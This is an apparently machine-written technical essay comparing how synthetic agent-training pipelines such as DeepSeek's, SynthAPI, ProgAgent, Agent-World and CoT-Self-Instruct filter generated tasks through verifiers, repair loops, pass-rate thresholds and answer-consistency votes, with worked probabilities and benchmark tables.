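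A model that solves problems well may still write poor checks. In the same study, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs in 87.1% of its attempts, the highest rate of 15 models, but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted the correct program and rejected known faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra scored about 82% on both measures. Hamdi and colleagues also tried having separate agents write the program and the tests, with a tester that could run the program but not read its source. This arrangement got all three attempts right 88.8% of the time, compared with at most 78.8% for the single agents. The pair used stronger models than the single agents, so the separation may account for only part of the difference.

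Seeing the failed solution may itself lead the agent to write a worse verifier. *Scoring Verifiers* (2025) found that every model it tested wrote worse test cases when shown a possibly incorrect solution. An agent that rewrites a verifier after a solution fails is in a similar position, because it has also seen a solution that may be wrong.

The loop can also go wrong when the agent edits the solution. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) sampled 100 invalid tests written by language models, and 28% of them required behaviour that wasn't in the specification. If a verifier includes a requirement like this and the agent changes the solution to meet it, the solution will pass the verifier but do something the user never wanted.

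The repair loop in *ProgAgent* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) can change more of the task. The reference solution may use only the provided tools. If it fails, the agent that built the task (Claude Opus 4.6) revises the data, the tools, the instruction or the verifier until the solution passes. Editing the instruction helps because the fault is often ambiguous wording, which changes to the code can't fix. But the list of things to revise doesn't include the solution itself, so if the solution is wrong, the loop could change everything else to fit it, including the instruction.

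ProgAgent guards against this with an audit, in which another agent writes its own solver for the largest version of the task and compares the verifier with the instruction. A new solver may interpret the request differently. The audit is less independent than it could be, because the auditor is also Claude Opus 4.6, its prompt begins "You have just built a task", and it may fix whatever it finds. Li and colleagues discard no tasks at this stage.

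DeepSeek has since added more checks. DeepSeek (2026), the report on its later model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, describes the model's ability to construct tasks as "far from perfect". DeepSeek now trains the model to write better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness, and audits tasks again whenever a new training run produces more attempts. For coding tasks, a separate agent reads the solvers' attempts and looks for mismatches between the task description and the points being graded. The stopping condition of the 2025 repair loop did not use the task description.

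### One success in a hundred attempts

DeepSeek used its general-agent tasks for reinforcement learning with DeepSeek-V3.2 and kept those with a non-zero pass@100 (at least one pass in 100 attempts). This left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. DeepSeek doesn't say how many candidates there were, so the share that failed the filter is unknown.

If every attempt passes independently with probability p, a task survives with probability

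1 − (1 − p)^100

This is only an approximation here, because p changes as the model learns. It still shows what kinds of task get through:

| Task | Chance of a pass per attempt | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible, with a strict verifier | 0 | 0 |
| Sound but extremely hard | 0.1% | 10% |
| Sound and very hard | 1% | 63% |
| The agent must guess one of 100 identifiers | 1% | 63% |
| Two equally likely readings, of which the verifier accepts one | 50% | nearly 100% |
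| Lenient verifier that accepts a fifth of attempts | 20% | nearly 100% |

Making so many attempts lets the filter keep many tasks at the edge of the model's ability. With only four attempts, a task with a 1% pass rate would survive just 4% of the time. But a lucky guess can keep a task in the set just as a correct solution can, and the filter almost never removes a task for having a lenient verifier. Even an impossible request survives if its verifier accepts one of the attempts.

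ProgAgent's filter also sets an upper limit on the pass rate. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempts each task eight times at each of four database sizes, and its pass rate must be above 0 and below 0.8 at every size, or between one and six passes out of eight. This removes verifiers that accept everything, as well as most tasks with a 1% pass rate. But ambiguous tasks can easily pass the filter. A task on which solvers guess correctly half the time would satisfy the rule at all four sizes with a probability of about 85%. The filter kept 215 of 250 candidates.

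### How hard DeepSeek's tasks were

DeepSeek tested a random sample of 50 general-agent tasks on the model it had used to write them, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and on three leading models of the time.

| Model | One attempt | At least one pass in two | At least one pass in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 12% | 18% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 47% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 51% | 65% | 74% |
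| GPT-5 Thinking | 62% | 75% | 82% |

DeepSeek concludes that the tasks are challenging. Impossible tasks would also lower scores, but they can explain only a minority of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's failures. That model failed 88% of its single attempts. GPT-5 passed 82% of the sampled tasks at least once in four attempts, so at most 18% were impossible.

That leaves out tasks with an ambiguous request or a lenient verifier, which models can also pass. A stronger model may even do better on some of them because it is better at guessing what the verifier's author intended. The sample is also only 50 tasks, so the 62% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

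DeepSeek also tested whether training on the tasks transfers to other environments. It took a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 already trained to imitate worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and applied reinforcement learning on the synthetic general-agent tasks alone. Scores rose substantially on τ²-bench and on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, two tool-use benchmarks whose environments were not in the training data. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning covered only search and code, didn't improve on these benchmarks.

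This is good evidence that the model learned something from the generated tasks that it didn't learn from search and code tasks. It is weaker evidence that the repair rule or the pass@100 filter helps, because DeepSeek didn't train a model on unfiltered tasks for comparison.

### SynthAPI's two conditions

SynthAPI, the pipeline of Szot and colleagues, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write shopping, music, finance and other apps, each with its own database schema and tools. In symbols, the task tuple from the first section is

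T = (x, v, Db⁰, π*)

for the instruction, verifier, starting database and reference solution. Gemini writes them in that order. SynthAPI then keeps the task only if both of these conditions hold:

v(Db⁰) = 0

v(Exec(π*, Db⁰)) = 1

Here Exec(π*, Db⁰) is the database after the solution has run. The first condition removes tasks that are already complete and verifiers that accept a run in which the agent does nothing. It also removes legitimate tasks in which the right response is to leave the database unchanged, such as refusing a forbidden refund. The second condition removes tasks whose solution crashes, lacks a necessary record or tool, or produces a result that the verifier rejects.

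Since SynthAPI discards failures instead of repairing them, it never weakens a verifier to make a solution pass. It also helps that Gemini writes the verifier before any data exists, because the verifier then has to recognise the right product from its description and can't just contain its number. However, both conditions can hold when the verifier is lenient or when the verifier and solution share a misreading. SynthAPI relies mainly on its prompt to keep instructions clear, but the prompt asks for one or two casual sentences of roughly 15 to 40 words, which leaves little room to settle unusual cases.

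### An identifier that the agent cannot find

SynthAPI prompts Gemini to write a solution program that makes every change through the public tools and does not read the database directly. The program can still contain identifiers that Gemini copied from the database.

Suppose a shop sells two blue mugs. Product 318 is made by a company called Orla, and product 322 by Finch. The instruction is "Add the blue mug made by Orla to my cart." In simplified form, the code is:

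```python
def verify(db):
    return any(p.name == "Blue mug" and p.maker == "Orla" for p in db.cart)

def solve(db):
    add_to_cart(db, 318)
```

Whether an agent can do the task depends on what a search tool returns, though the solution never calls that tool. In one version of the shop, the search results include the maker, and in another they show only the number, name and price.

| | Search shows the maker | Search omits the maker |
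|---|---|---|
| v(Db⁰) | 0 | 0 |
| v(Exec(π*, Db⁰)) | 1 | 1 |
| What the agent can do | Look up the right mug | Guess between two mugs |

SynthAPI's conditions give the same results in both shops. A solution that had to search for the mug by its maker would fail in the second shop, and the failure would show that information was missing.

One easy test would be to renumber the products and run the same solution again. `add_to_cart(db, 318)` would then fail or add the wrong product, while a program that looked up the number would still work. A failure would show that this solution doesn't show how to find the mug, but it wouldn't prove that the task is broken. SynthAPI already has most of what this test requires, because it can combine one instruction, verifier and solution with several starting databases, but the mug's number must differ between them for the test to work.

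Extra data can cause a related problem by making a request ambiguous. After creating the records that a task needs, Gemini adds batches of distractors, such as similar-looking orders or products in the same category. It is instructed not to add distractors that complete the task or stop the solution from working. But if the user wants to return "my coffee machine" and a distractor is a second coffee machine order, the request no longer identifies one order, even though the distractor follows both rules. The solution still returns the intended order because it contains that order's number. The verifier might accept either order or only the first one it finds, depending on how it searches. A solution that had to search by description might find the second order instead.

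### Four attempts through the agent's own tools

The next step in SynthAPI partly closes this gap. Szot and colleagues had GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, attempt the tasks through the same interface that the trained agents would use. GLM-5.2 had to discover the available tools, read their documentation and call them from Python code. The researchers gave it up to four attempts at each task, kept the first attempt that passed, and dropped the task if none did.

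A success here means that an agent reached an accepted result without seeing the whole database. If the agent has to guess among equally plausible records, the chance of at least one success in four attempts is about 94% for two records, as in the first section's order task, 34% for ten and 4% for a hundred. The filter therefore removes most tasks that require guessing among many records, but keeps nearly all of those that require guessing between two. In the shop that omits the maker, the student model would learn from an attempt in which GLM-5.2 chose between two indistinguishable mugs and happened to pick the right one.

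Allowing four attempts instead of DeepSeek's hundred filters out more lucky guesses, but also more hard tasks. Losing hard tasks matters less in SynthAPI's experiments because the student models learn by imitation and need a successful attempt to copy. Each task contributes only one attempt, so an easy task doesn't outweigh a hard one by producing more successes. Szot and colleagues chose imitation because running reinforcement learning for every combination of settings would have taken too much compute.

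### Variety of tools and databases

The 64 apps have 10,472 tools in total, and Szot and colleagues trained 849 models on different selections of the 458,752 tasks. The models had 2, 4, 9 or 27 billion parameters. Four quantities describe each selection:

- A, the number of apps;
- T, the number of instructions per app;
- S, the number of starting databases per instruction;
- D, the number of batches of data in each database, including the essential one.

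The number of tasks is N = A · T · S, and the best combination depended on N. For the 9-billion-parameter model, eight apps worked best with 64 to 512 tasks, but 64 apps were clearly best with 4,096 or more. The smaller sets of apps hadn't run out of possible tasks. Even with 1,024 instructions per app, the tasks used only about half of the tools in a typical app.

The results for databases were similar. One database per instruction was best for small training sets, two for sets of 512 to 4,096 tasks, and four for larger ones. Distractors also helped most in large training sets.

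Szot and colleagues combined these results in a formula that predicts a model's score. They set the score to 0 for the model before training and to 1 for the best result that any trained model achieved, then averaged it over AppWorld and a set of unseen SynthAPI apps:

P = σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A · S · D)) · σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)^ν

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1. The researchers fitted the constants separately for each model size. The first factor is a ceiling set by the variety of apps and databases and the amount of distractor data. The second is how close the model gets to that ceiling as the number of instructions per app grows. Once T is large, adding instructions hardly changes the second factor, but adding apps, databases or distractors still raises the first.

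Two ways of building a set of 32,768 tasks illustrate this:

| | Many instructions | Many apps and databases |
|---|---|---|
| Apps (A) | 32 | 64 |
| Instructions per app (T) | 1,024 | 128 |
| Databases per instruction (S) | 1 | 4 |
| Batches of data (D) | 2 | 4 |
| Predicted score, 9-billion model | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| AppWorld, harder split, 4-billion model | 38.4% | 45.0% |
| AppWorld, harder split, 9-billion model | 53.0% | 56.2% |
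| AppWorld, harder split, 27-billion model | 73.8% | 74.1% |

The predicted scores follow from the published constants for the 9-billion-parameter model (c₀ = −0.25, c_A = 0.236, b₀ = −0.41, b_T = 0.495 and ν = 1.46). The more varied set gave better results at every model size, but by only 0.3 percentage points on AppWorld for the largest model.

Szot and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it without the runs that used the most computing power, then predicting those runs' results. The average error was 0.0285 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.1706 for a formula that used only the number of tasks. In a smaller experiment with SimSAT's data, using more apps also gave better results once there were 1,024 tasks. The full formula has been fitted only to SynthAPI's data, so its constants may not apply to other pipelines.

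ProgAgent provides some independent support for the finding about databases. Li and colleagues kept each instruction and verifier fixed while increasing the number of database rows up to eightfold. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on all four database sizes solved 38.3% of LOCA-bench, a benchmark of tasks in large environments, compared with 23.7% when trained only on the smallest databases.

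The formula has no term for the share of tasks that are broken. When instructions are reused, a misleading instruction or a lenient verifier can cause the same error with every database it is paired with. Reuse also makes it less work to look for these errors, since the more varied set of 32,768 tasks contains only 8,192 different instructions. An auditor could review each instruction and verifier once, then check automatically that every database contains exactly one record matching the description.

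## Agent-World: keeping tasks that repeated attempts can solve

DeepSeek and SynthAPI both keep a task after a single successful attempt, which may be a lucky guess. Agent-World, published in April 2026 by researchers at Renmin University of China and ByteDance, has an agent attempt each task five times and requires at least two successes. Requiring a second success removes most tasks that depend on luck, but it is much less effective against ambiguous instructions. A wrong reference answer can also survive if the agent tends to make the same mistake as the program that produced the answer.

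### Databases from the web, tools from a model

In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) started from about 2,000 themes, such as hotels, calendars and food delivery. Many came from descriptions of servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to other software. For each theme, a research agent searched the web for structured data and built a database from it. Another agent wrote tools for the database and tests for those tools. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 distinct tools.

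Agent-World kept a tool if it compiled and passed more than half of its test cases. Requiring a perfect score could reject correct tools, because the tests may themselves be wrong, but this threshold can let faulty tools through. For example, a tool that lists a month's orders might leave out the last day. The reference solution and all later attempts would call the same tool and get the same wrong total, so repeated solving wouldn't reveal the fault. An agent that noticed the gap and included the missing orders in its total would be marked wrong.

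### Running the calls before writing the request

Agent-World makes some of its tasks from a graph of tools, in which a link between two tools means that a call to one could sensibly follow a call to the other. A random walk along the weighted links produces a sequence of calls, such as `list_orders()` followed by `return_order(102)`. Agent-World executes the sequence, and a language model then writes a request that these calls would fulfil, along with a reference answer and a list of grading criteria.

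Working backwards keeps the request from depending on an order that doesn't exist or a tool that crashes, because the calls have already run on this database. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar generator, which discards a sequence if any call fails, has invalid arguments or returns unusable output.

But a valid sequence of calls can still be paired with an ambiguous instruction. The model that writes the request has access to the sequence, which returned order 102. If it writes "Return my latest order", the calls still run, but the request could refer to either 101 or 102. Agent-World's method of making tasks harder adds to this risk. It lengthens the walk, includes more loosely related tools, and rewrites the request to hide tool names and the order of the steps. The rewrite can easily remove a detail that identified the right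 record.

Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) criticise tool graphs whose links are random or based on a model's judgement. Their system *ToolSpace*, which came after Agent-World and has the same lead author, takes its links from records of agents at work, mostly on real services. It links two consecutive calls if the second uses a value that the first returned, or reads or changes an object that the first changed. Sharing a constant such as `limit=10` doesn't create a link. ToolSpace also links a failed call to a different tool that then succeeds.

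If call *i* occurs N_i times in the records, and call *j* comes directly after it N_ij times, the weight of the link and the chance of following it are

w(i, j) = N_ij / N_i

P(j | i) = w(i, j) / Σ_u w(i, u)

where the sum covers only the calls that are possible in the current state. When Dong, Sun and colleagues used links judged by a language model instead, the 35-billion-parameter model they trained scored 5.4 to 8.0 points lower on each of five benchmarks. Ignoring the weights cost 3.5 to 6.2 points. Realistic sequences therefore seem to make better training data, but the comparison doesn't measure how clear the instructions were.

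### Writing the request first and computing the answer

Agent-World's other tasks start with the request. A model reads the environment schema and writes a complex request that doesn't mention the tools or the database. It then writes a Python program that uses the tools to solve the request. The program can include loops, conditions and totals that a simple walk can't express. If it crashes, an agent debugs it. Once the program runs, its output becomes the reference answer. A model then reads the request, the program and the answer, and writes a verification script, which an agent also debugs.

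Consider the three orders from the first section, all placed in May, and the request "How much did I spend in May?" The generated code could be:

```python
def solve():
    return sum(o["price"] for o in list_orders()
               if o["placed"].startswith("05"))

def verify(answer, reference=135):
    return abs(answer - reference) < 0.01
```

The program returns $135. A solver that leaves out the pending order would get $110, which is also defensible. Debugging doesn't help, because both programs run without errors. The verification script isn't an independent check either, because the model that wrote it had already seen the program and its answer. SynthAPI avoids this problem by writing the verifier before the data and the solution. In Agent-World, the five attempts are the first independent check of an answer from a program that runs.

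### What the attempts have to agree with

For a program task to be kept, the verification script must accept at least two of the five attempts. For a graph task, at least two runs must reach a consistent answer, but it is unclear from the description whether their answers must match the reference answer or only each other. Dong, Lu and colleagues call the step "consistency verification" on their project page. The program tasks supposedly follow the same protocol, which suggests that the graph attempts also have to match the reference.

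The two versions of the rule would have very different effects. Suppose the instruction leaves several answers equally plausible and the agent picks one at random each time:

| Number of plausible answers | Chance that at least two attempts match the reference | Chance that at least two attempts match each other |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 100% |
| 4 | 37% | 100% |
| 10 | 8% | 70% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% |

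With four or fewer possible answers, five attempts always contain a repeat, so a rule that requires only agreement among attempts removes nothing.

Such a rule would also keep tasks whose reference answer is wrong. Suppose the request is "What did my delivered orders cost in total?" and the reference answer is mistakenly $135. If all five attempts correctly return $110, they agree with each other, so the task is kept, and every correct answer then counts as a failure in training. Comparing the attempts with the reference answer, as Reflection did for its science questions, would expose the problem.

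### How much two successes in five lets through

Assume from here on that attempts must match the reference. If each attempt does so independently with probability p, a task fails the filter only when none or exactly one of the five attempts succeeds. It therefore survives with probability

S(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^5 − 5p(1 − p)^4

Other systems that write requests from executed calls use different thresholds. *ToolVerse* (Zhou, Yue and colleagues, 2026) keeps a task if at least one of up to eight attempts succeeds. For reinforcement learning, ToolSpace keeps only tasks with one or two successes in 16 attempts. The table compares these rules with a hypothetical rule that requires five successes in five attempts.

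| Chance of success per attempt | At least 1 of 8 (ToolVerse) | At least 2 of 5 (Agent-World) | 1 or 2 of 16 (ToolSpace) | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% | 15% | nearly 0 |
| 10% | 57% | 8% | 60% | nearly 0 |
| 30% | 94% | 47% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 98% | 66% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 91% | nearly 0 | 8% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 0 | 59% |

Agent-World's rule works well against guessing. If the agent has to pick one of ten identifiers at random, the task is kept 8% of the time, compared with 41% if one success in five were enough. But the chance of keeping a task depends only on how often the agent succeeds, so the rule also discards 92% of sound tasks that the agent solves one time in ten.

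Ambiguous tasks usually pass the filter. Suppose 60% of attempts at the May question include the pending order and 40% leave it out. The filter keeps the task with probability 91% if the reference program also includes the order and returns $135, and with probability 66% if it leaves the order out and returns $110.

Requiring five successes out of five would reduce these chances to 8% and 1%. But the rule would also discard 41% of sound tasks that the agent solves nine times in ten, and 99% of those it solves four times in ten. Most of the remaining tasks would be too easy to teach much to a model of similar ability.

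ToolSpace's rule removes nearly all 60/40 splits, but only because the agent succeeds too often on them. It keeps 60% of the tasks where the agent has to guess among ten possibilities. Dong, Sun and colleagues chose this rule to find informative training tasks, and they had already replayed each recorded sequence from the starting state to confirm that it passed the checks. That replay doesn't test whether the instruction leads an agent to the same result.

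Which tasks are kept depends on the definition of success as well as the threshold. In ToolVerse, Zhou, Yue and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if it includes all the recorded calls with the same arguments. They allow some changes in order, but an agent that reaches the right result with different tools fails. Requiring one success in eight attempts is therefore stricter than it looks, and may remove some sound tasks.

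Agent-World could get more information from the same five attempts by comparing the failures. In the 60/40 example, both totals have a 58% chance of appearing at least twice. If the filter also rejected tasks on which two failed attempts gave the same answer, the survival rates would fall from 91% to 34% and from 66% to 9%. This rule would not affect a hard but sound task whose wrong answers were all different. But some sound tasks lead to a common mistake, so inspecting the flagged tasks would be better than deleting them automatically.

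### When the solver repeats the mistake

The same formula gives the chance that a task with a wrong reference answer is kept, except that p is now the chance that an attempt makes the same mistake as the reference. If the agent repeats an unusual mistake 5% of the time, the chance is about 2%. If it repeats a natural misreading 60% of the time, the chance is 91%, which is higher than the 66% for a task with a correct reference answer that the agent solves in 40% of attempts.

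The filter can therefore remove many wrong references without greatly reducing their share of the remaining tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 candidates are sound and the agent solves each of them with probability 40%. The other 100 have wrong references, half of them odd slips and half natural misreadings. The filter keeps about 597 sound tasks, one of the slips and 46 of the misreadings. It removes more than half of the wrong references, but their share falls only from 10% to about 7% because it also removes a third of the sound tasks.

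Research on question answering suggests that models often repeat their mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when a model's default answer and 15 random samples all give the same wrong answer. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), such errors stay as common or become more common as models get larger. It also cites a study that tested GPT-4.1 on a set of hard science questions. When more than 80% of the model's samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. In the paper's own experiments, reasoning made a model's errors more consistent.

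These rates don't apply directly to tool tasks, where feedback from the database may reveal to an agent that something is wrong. But feedback helps little with the May question, because the data don't determine whether a pending order counts as spending. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote Agent-World's requests, reference programs and grading criteria. If it also made the five attempts, it would probably repeat many of its misreadings. Attempts by a different model would help to the extent that its misreadings differ.

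### Tasks solved once in ten attempts

Agent-World measured difficulty by having Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, a strong ByteDance model, attempt each task ten times. The model reportedly solved a small fraction of the tasks every time, most tasks only once, and some not at all. This is surprising because the tasks had supposedly passed a filter requiring two successes in five attempts.

If "most" means more than half, it is barely possible that the model solved most tasks exactly once in ten attempts. The expected share of such tasks is highest when every task has a 10% chance of success per attempt, and even then it is only about 39%. "Most" may instead mean that one success was the most common result, or that most tasks had one success or none.

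Even the looser reading is hard to reconcile with the filter. Suppose the solver and the test model are equally good, and each candidate task has either a 10% or a 40% chance of being solved on each attempt. For half of the surviving tasks to have at most one success in ten new attempts, about 94% of the candidates would have to be the harder kind, and the filter would discard 88% of all candidates. That is possible, but it would be a wasteful way to build a training set.

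Perhaps the team measured difficulty before filtering, or made the tasks harder afterwards. A stronger solver in the filter could also explain the gap, but that solver would not be GPT-OSS-120B, which scores 4.7% on MCP-Mark, compared with 54.7% for Seed 2.0. For the graph tasks, the weaker agreement rule is a simpler explanation, because two attempts could agree on an answer that doesn't match the reference or meet the grading criteria. Some of the low pass rates would then come from faulty grading, and we can't tell these tasks from hard ones by pass rate alone.

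### Training results and the missing comparison

Agent-World trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It first trained them to imitate 40,000 attempts by an internal ByteDance model, then trained them on 5,000 generated tasks with Group Relative Policy Optimization. The table shows their scores on MCP-Mark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL V4) and τ²-bench.

| Model | MCP-Mark | BFCL V4 | τ²-bench |
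|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.4% | 40.4% | 26.2% |
| EnvScaler-8B | 5.6% | 47.6% | 37.9% |
| Agent-World-8B | 8.9% | 51.4% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.4% | 41.0% | 32.4% |
| Agent-World-14B | 13.3% | 55.8% | 60.9% |

The τ²-bench column is the plain average of the retail, telecom and airline scores. Dong, Lu and colleagues list higher averages for their own models, 61.8% and 65.4%, which don't follow from the three scores beside them. The improvement is large with either set of averages.

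Adding environments also raised the average score on four groups of test tasks, from 18.4% with none to 38.5% with 1,978, though the gains were smaller after 500. In another experiment, an agent diagnosed the trained model's failures and guided the generation of new tasks for the environments where it did worst. Dong, Lu and colleagues report that two rounds of this added 5.2 points on τ²-bench, 3.4 on BFCL V4 and 8.6 on the database part of MCP-Mark.

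None of these experiments tests the filter separately. That would require training the same model on unfiltered tasks, or on equally large sets selected with different thresholds. Much of the improvement could also come from imitating a strong ByteDance model, so the scores are evidence for the whole pipeline rather than for the rule of two successes in five attempts.

The gains were much smaller when Dong, Sun and colleagues later ran tests on seven benchmarks, most of which involve long tasks across several applications. Agent-World-8B averaged 8.9%, compared with 7.2% for the original Qwen3-8B, and half of the difference came from BFCL V4. Their own 8-billion-parameter model scored 19.6% before reinforcement learning. They attribute the weak results of earlier systems to training tasks that stay within a single environment. But their model also learned from Kimi K3, a newer and very large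 model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tasks.

Dong, Sun and colleagues also had three doctoral-level experts review every candidate test task they built with ToolSpace, along with its verification script. Each task needed approval from at least two of the experts.

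## Consistency filters in reasoning and database-query data

Agent-World keeps a task if two of five attempts match the reference answer. Researchers who generate mathematics problems, exam questions and database queries have tried other rules based on agreement, and some measured how their rule affected training.

### When the majority contradicts the reference

Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, had Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, write new problems in the style of existing ones. The model reasons step by step and produces a problem together with its answer, a. It then attempts the finished problem K times without seeing a. If m is the most common answer among the attempts, the rule is to keep the problem only if

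m = a

Yu and colleagues call this Answer-Consistency. They compared it with an older rule that keeps a problem if at least half of the attempts agree, whether or not they match the reference. They then used Group Relative Policy Optimization to train a model on the problems each rule kept, and averaged each model's accuracy over three mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

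| Rule | Problems kept | Accuracy after training | Accuracy with 893 problems each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5,000 | 53.0% | 50.9% |
| At least half of the attempts agree | 4,034 | 55.1% | 52.7% or 53.1% |
| The most common answer matches the reference | 2,926 | 57.2% | 54.2% |

The paper gives both figures for the agreement rule, in different tables. Matching the reference worked better, but only by 1.1 to 1.5 points when the sets were the same size. With the full sets the lead was 2.1 points, and more than half of that came from one mathematics test with 40 problems.

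Based on the numbers of problems kept, at least 1,108 problems passed the agreement rule but failed Answer-Consistency. On each of these, at least half of the attempts agreed on an answer that contradicted the reference.

The gap was much larger when the model wrote its answers without reasoning first. The agreement rule then kept 3,369 of 5,000 problems, but the most common answer matched the reference on only 646. Most of the other references were presumably wrong. Training on the 3,369 problems gave 43.2%, hardly better than the 42.7% without a filter, while training on the 646 gave 45.1%.

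Yu and colleagues argue that a match between the written answer and the model's attempts is informative because the model has more information when it writes the answer than when it attempts the problem. For example, a model that builds an equation from its roots doesn't have to solve it. The written answer and the attempts can therefore come from different lines of reasoning, even though the same model produces both. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that a mismatch may mean the problem is too difficult rather than that its answer is wrong.

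### One vote with three explanations

Consider the customer from the first section, whose May orders cost $40, $70 and $25, the last of them still pending. Suppose the reference answer to a question about these orders is $135. Of eight attempts, five return $110 and three return $135. Any of the following questions could produce this vote:

| Question | Correct answer | Explanation of the vote | Remedy |
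|---|---|---|---|
| "How much did I spend in May?" | $110 or $135 | The question is ambiguous | Rewrite the question |
| "What did my May orders cost, including any not yet delivered?" | $135 | Five attempts missed the pending order | Keep the task |
| "What did my delivered May orders cost?" | $110 | The reference is wrong, and three attempts share its mistake | Correct the reference |

Answer-Consistency rejects all three tasks because the most common answer, $110, differs from the reference. The agreement rule keeps all three because five of eight attempts agree. No other threshold would separate the tasks, because their votes are identical and only their wording differs. Some methods train on the majority answer, which would correct the reference for the task about delivered orders but make the reference wrong for the task about all orders.

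How wrong answers group together can provide a clue, as with Agent-World's failed attempts, and can matter more to the vote than the pass rate does. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives the example of drawing nine responses at random from a set of 20, eight of them correct, and taking the most common answer. This vote is right 20.5% of the time if all 12 wrong responses agree and 97.8% of the time if they all differ.

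Answer-Consistency therefore tends to keep hard problems on which solvers give different wrong answers, and to reject those on which many solvers give the same wrong answer, even when the question is clear.

### Hard questions with a popular wrong answer

Bahuguna (*When Self-Consistency Backfires*, 2026) measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, whose questions have carefully designed wrong options. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question 64 times. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a single answer with that of a majority vote over 64 answers.

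| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowers accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 49.5–63.6% | 59.1–71.7% |
| Average accuracy, single answer | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |

Bahuguna had predicted a rate of at least 33% before analysing 151 of the questions, and the rates on those were 60.3% and 65.6%.

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average slightly, because the losses were usually smaller than the gains. Suppose a model picks the correct option 20% of the time and one particular wrong option 60% of the time. A vote over 64 answers is almost never right, so voting lowers accuracy on that question by about 20 points. In cases like this, the lost accuracy comes from lucky guesses rather than knowledge of the answer.

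For a filter, the accuracy of the vote matters more than the comparison with a single answer. Experts wrote the GPQA questions and answers, so most mismatches are probably model errors. Using Answer-Consistency with Qwen2.5-7B would discard about 63% of the questions, even though most of those discarded are sound.

High agreement wasn't a reliable sign of a correct answer either:

| Share of the 64 answers that agree | Qwen2.5-7B: vote correct | Llama-3-8B: vote correct |
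|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 33.9% of 56 questions | 30.4% of 79 |
| 50–75% | 27.7% of 83 | 33.3% of 84 |
| 75–100% | 52.5% of 59 | 28.6% of 35 |

Using Qwen's agreed answer as the reference whenever agreement was at least 75% would make 28 of 59 references wrong. The Llama figures are less informative because that model scores barely above the 25% expected from random guessing.

Bahuguna also tested whether a few answers could show where voting is safe. The procedure draws eight answers, accepts the most common one if at least six agree, and otherwise votes over 64. It scored 36.8% with Qwen and 31.2% with Llama, almost the same as always voting over 64, and none of the 22 settings tested did meaningfully better. But this is a weak test of whether agreement predicts the harm, because the procedure returns the most common answer either way. It can save samples but can rarely avoid a popular mistake.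 The agreement table is stronger evidence, though it uses all 64 answers instead of a few.

### Fresh contexts and paraphrases

Repeated attempts usually use the same wording. Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, also varied the wording. Given only the name of a topic, Google's small model Gemma 4 E2B writes a question x, an explanation and an answer a. It then answers x in a fresh context, without the explanation or the answer. Finally, it paraphrases the question as x′ and answers that too. If â(x) is the answer it gives to x, the model keeps the question only if

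â(x) = a and â(x′) = a

Sick and colleagues then discard questions that the model in training answers correctly in every attempt, because it would learn little from them. The table shows the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, as they added each step.

| Training data | MMLU |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.5% |
| All generated questions | 42.7% |
| Questions that pass both answer checks | 45.4% |
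| The same, without questions the model always answers correctly | 47.7% |

Answering a question in a fresh context tests whether the question contains everything its writer knew. A model that has just decided that "my latest order" means order 102 can give a confident answer that the words alone don't support. Shen and colleagues' judge had the same advantage because it had no memory of how a task was made.

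The two answer checks added 2.7 points, perhaps mainly by removing badly written questions. In this training method, the generated answer is only a hint shown to one copy of the model, and the copy in training learns to match that copy's predictions. When Sick and colleagues turned off the filters and replaced 75% of the answers with wrong ones, the score fell by only 1.9 points, so removing wrong answers can't easily explain the 2.7-point gain. But both differences are small, and the full method's score had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across three runs.

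Sick and colleagues use the paraphrase to reject questions whose answer depends on incidental wording, which they take as a sign of more than one reading. This works only if the paraphrase leads the solver to another reading. The model has to interpret a sentence before it can reword it, and an instruction to preserve the meaning tells it to preserve its own interpretation. Suppose it takes "Return my latest order" to mean the latest delivered order. It might write:

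- "Please return my most recent order", which is just as ambiguous, so the solver may make the same choice again;
- "Please return the last order that I received", which settles the question in favour of the model's reading.

Either paraphrase would pass. "Return the last order I placed" would lead to the pending order 103 and expose the problem, but a model that missed that reading is unlikely to write it. A better test would ask a different model for two readings of the request that lead to different results.

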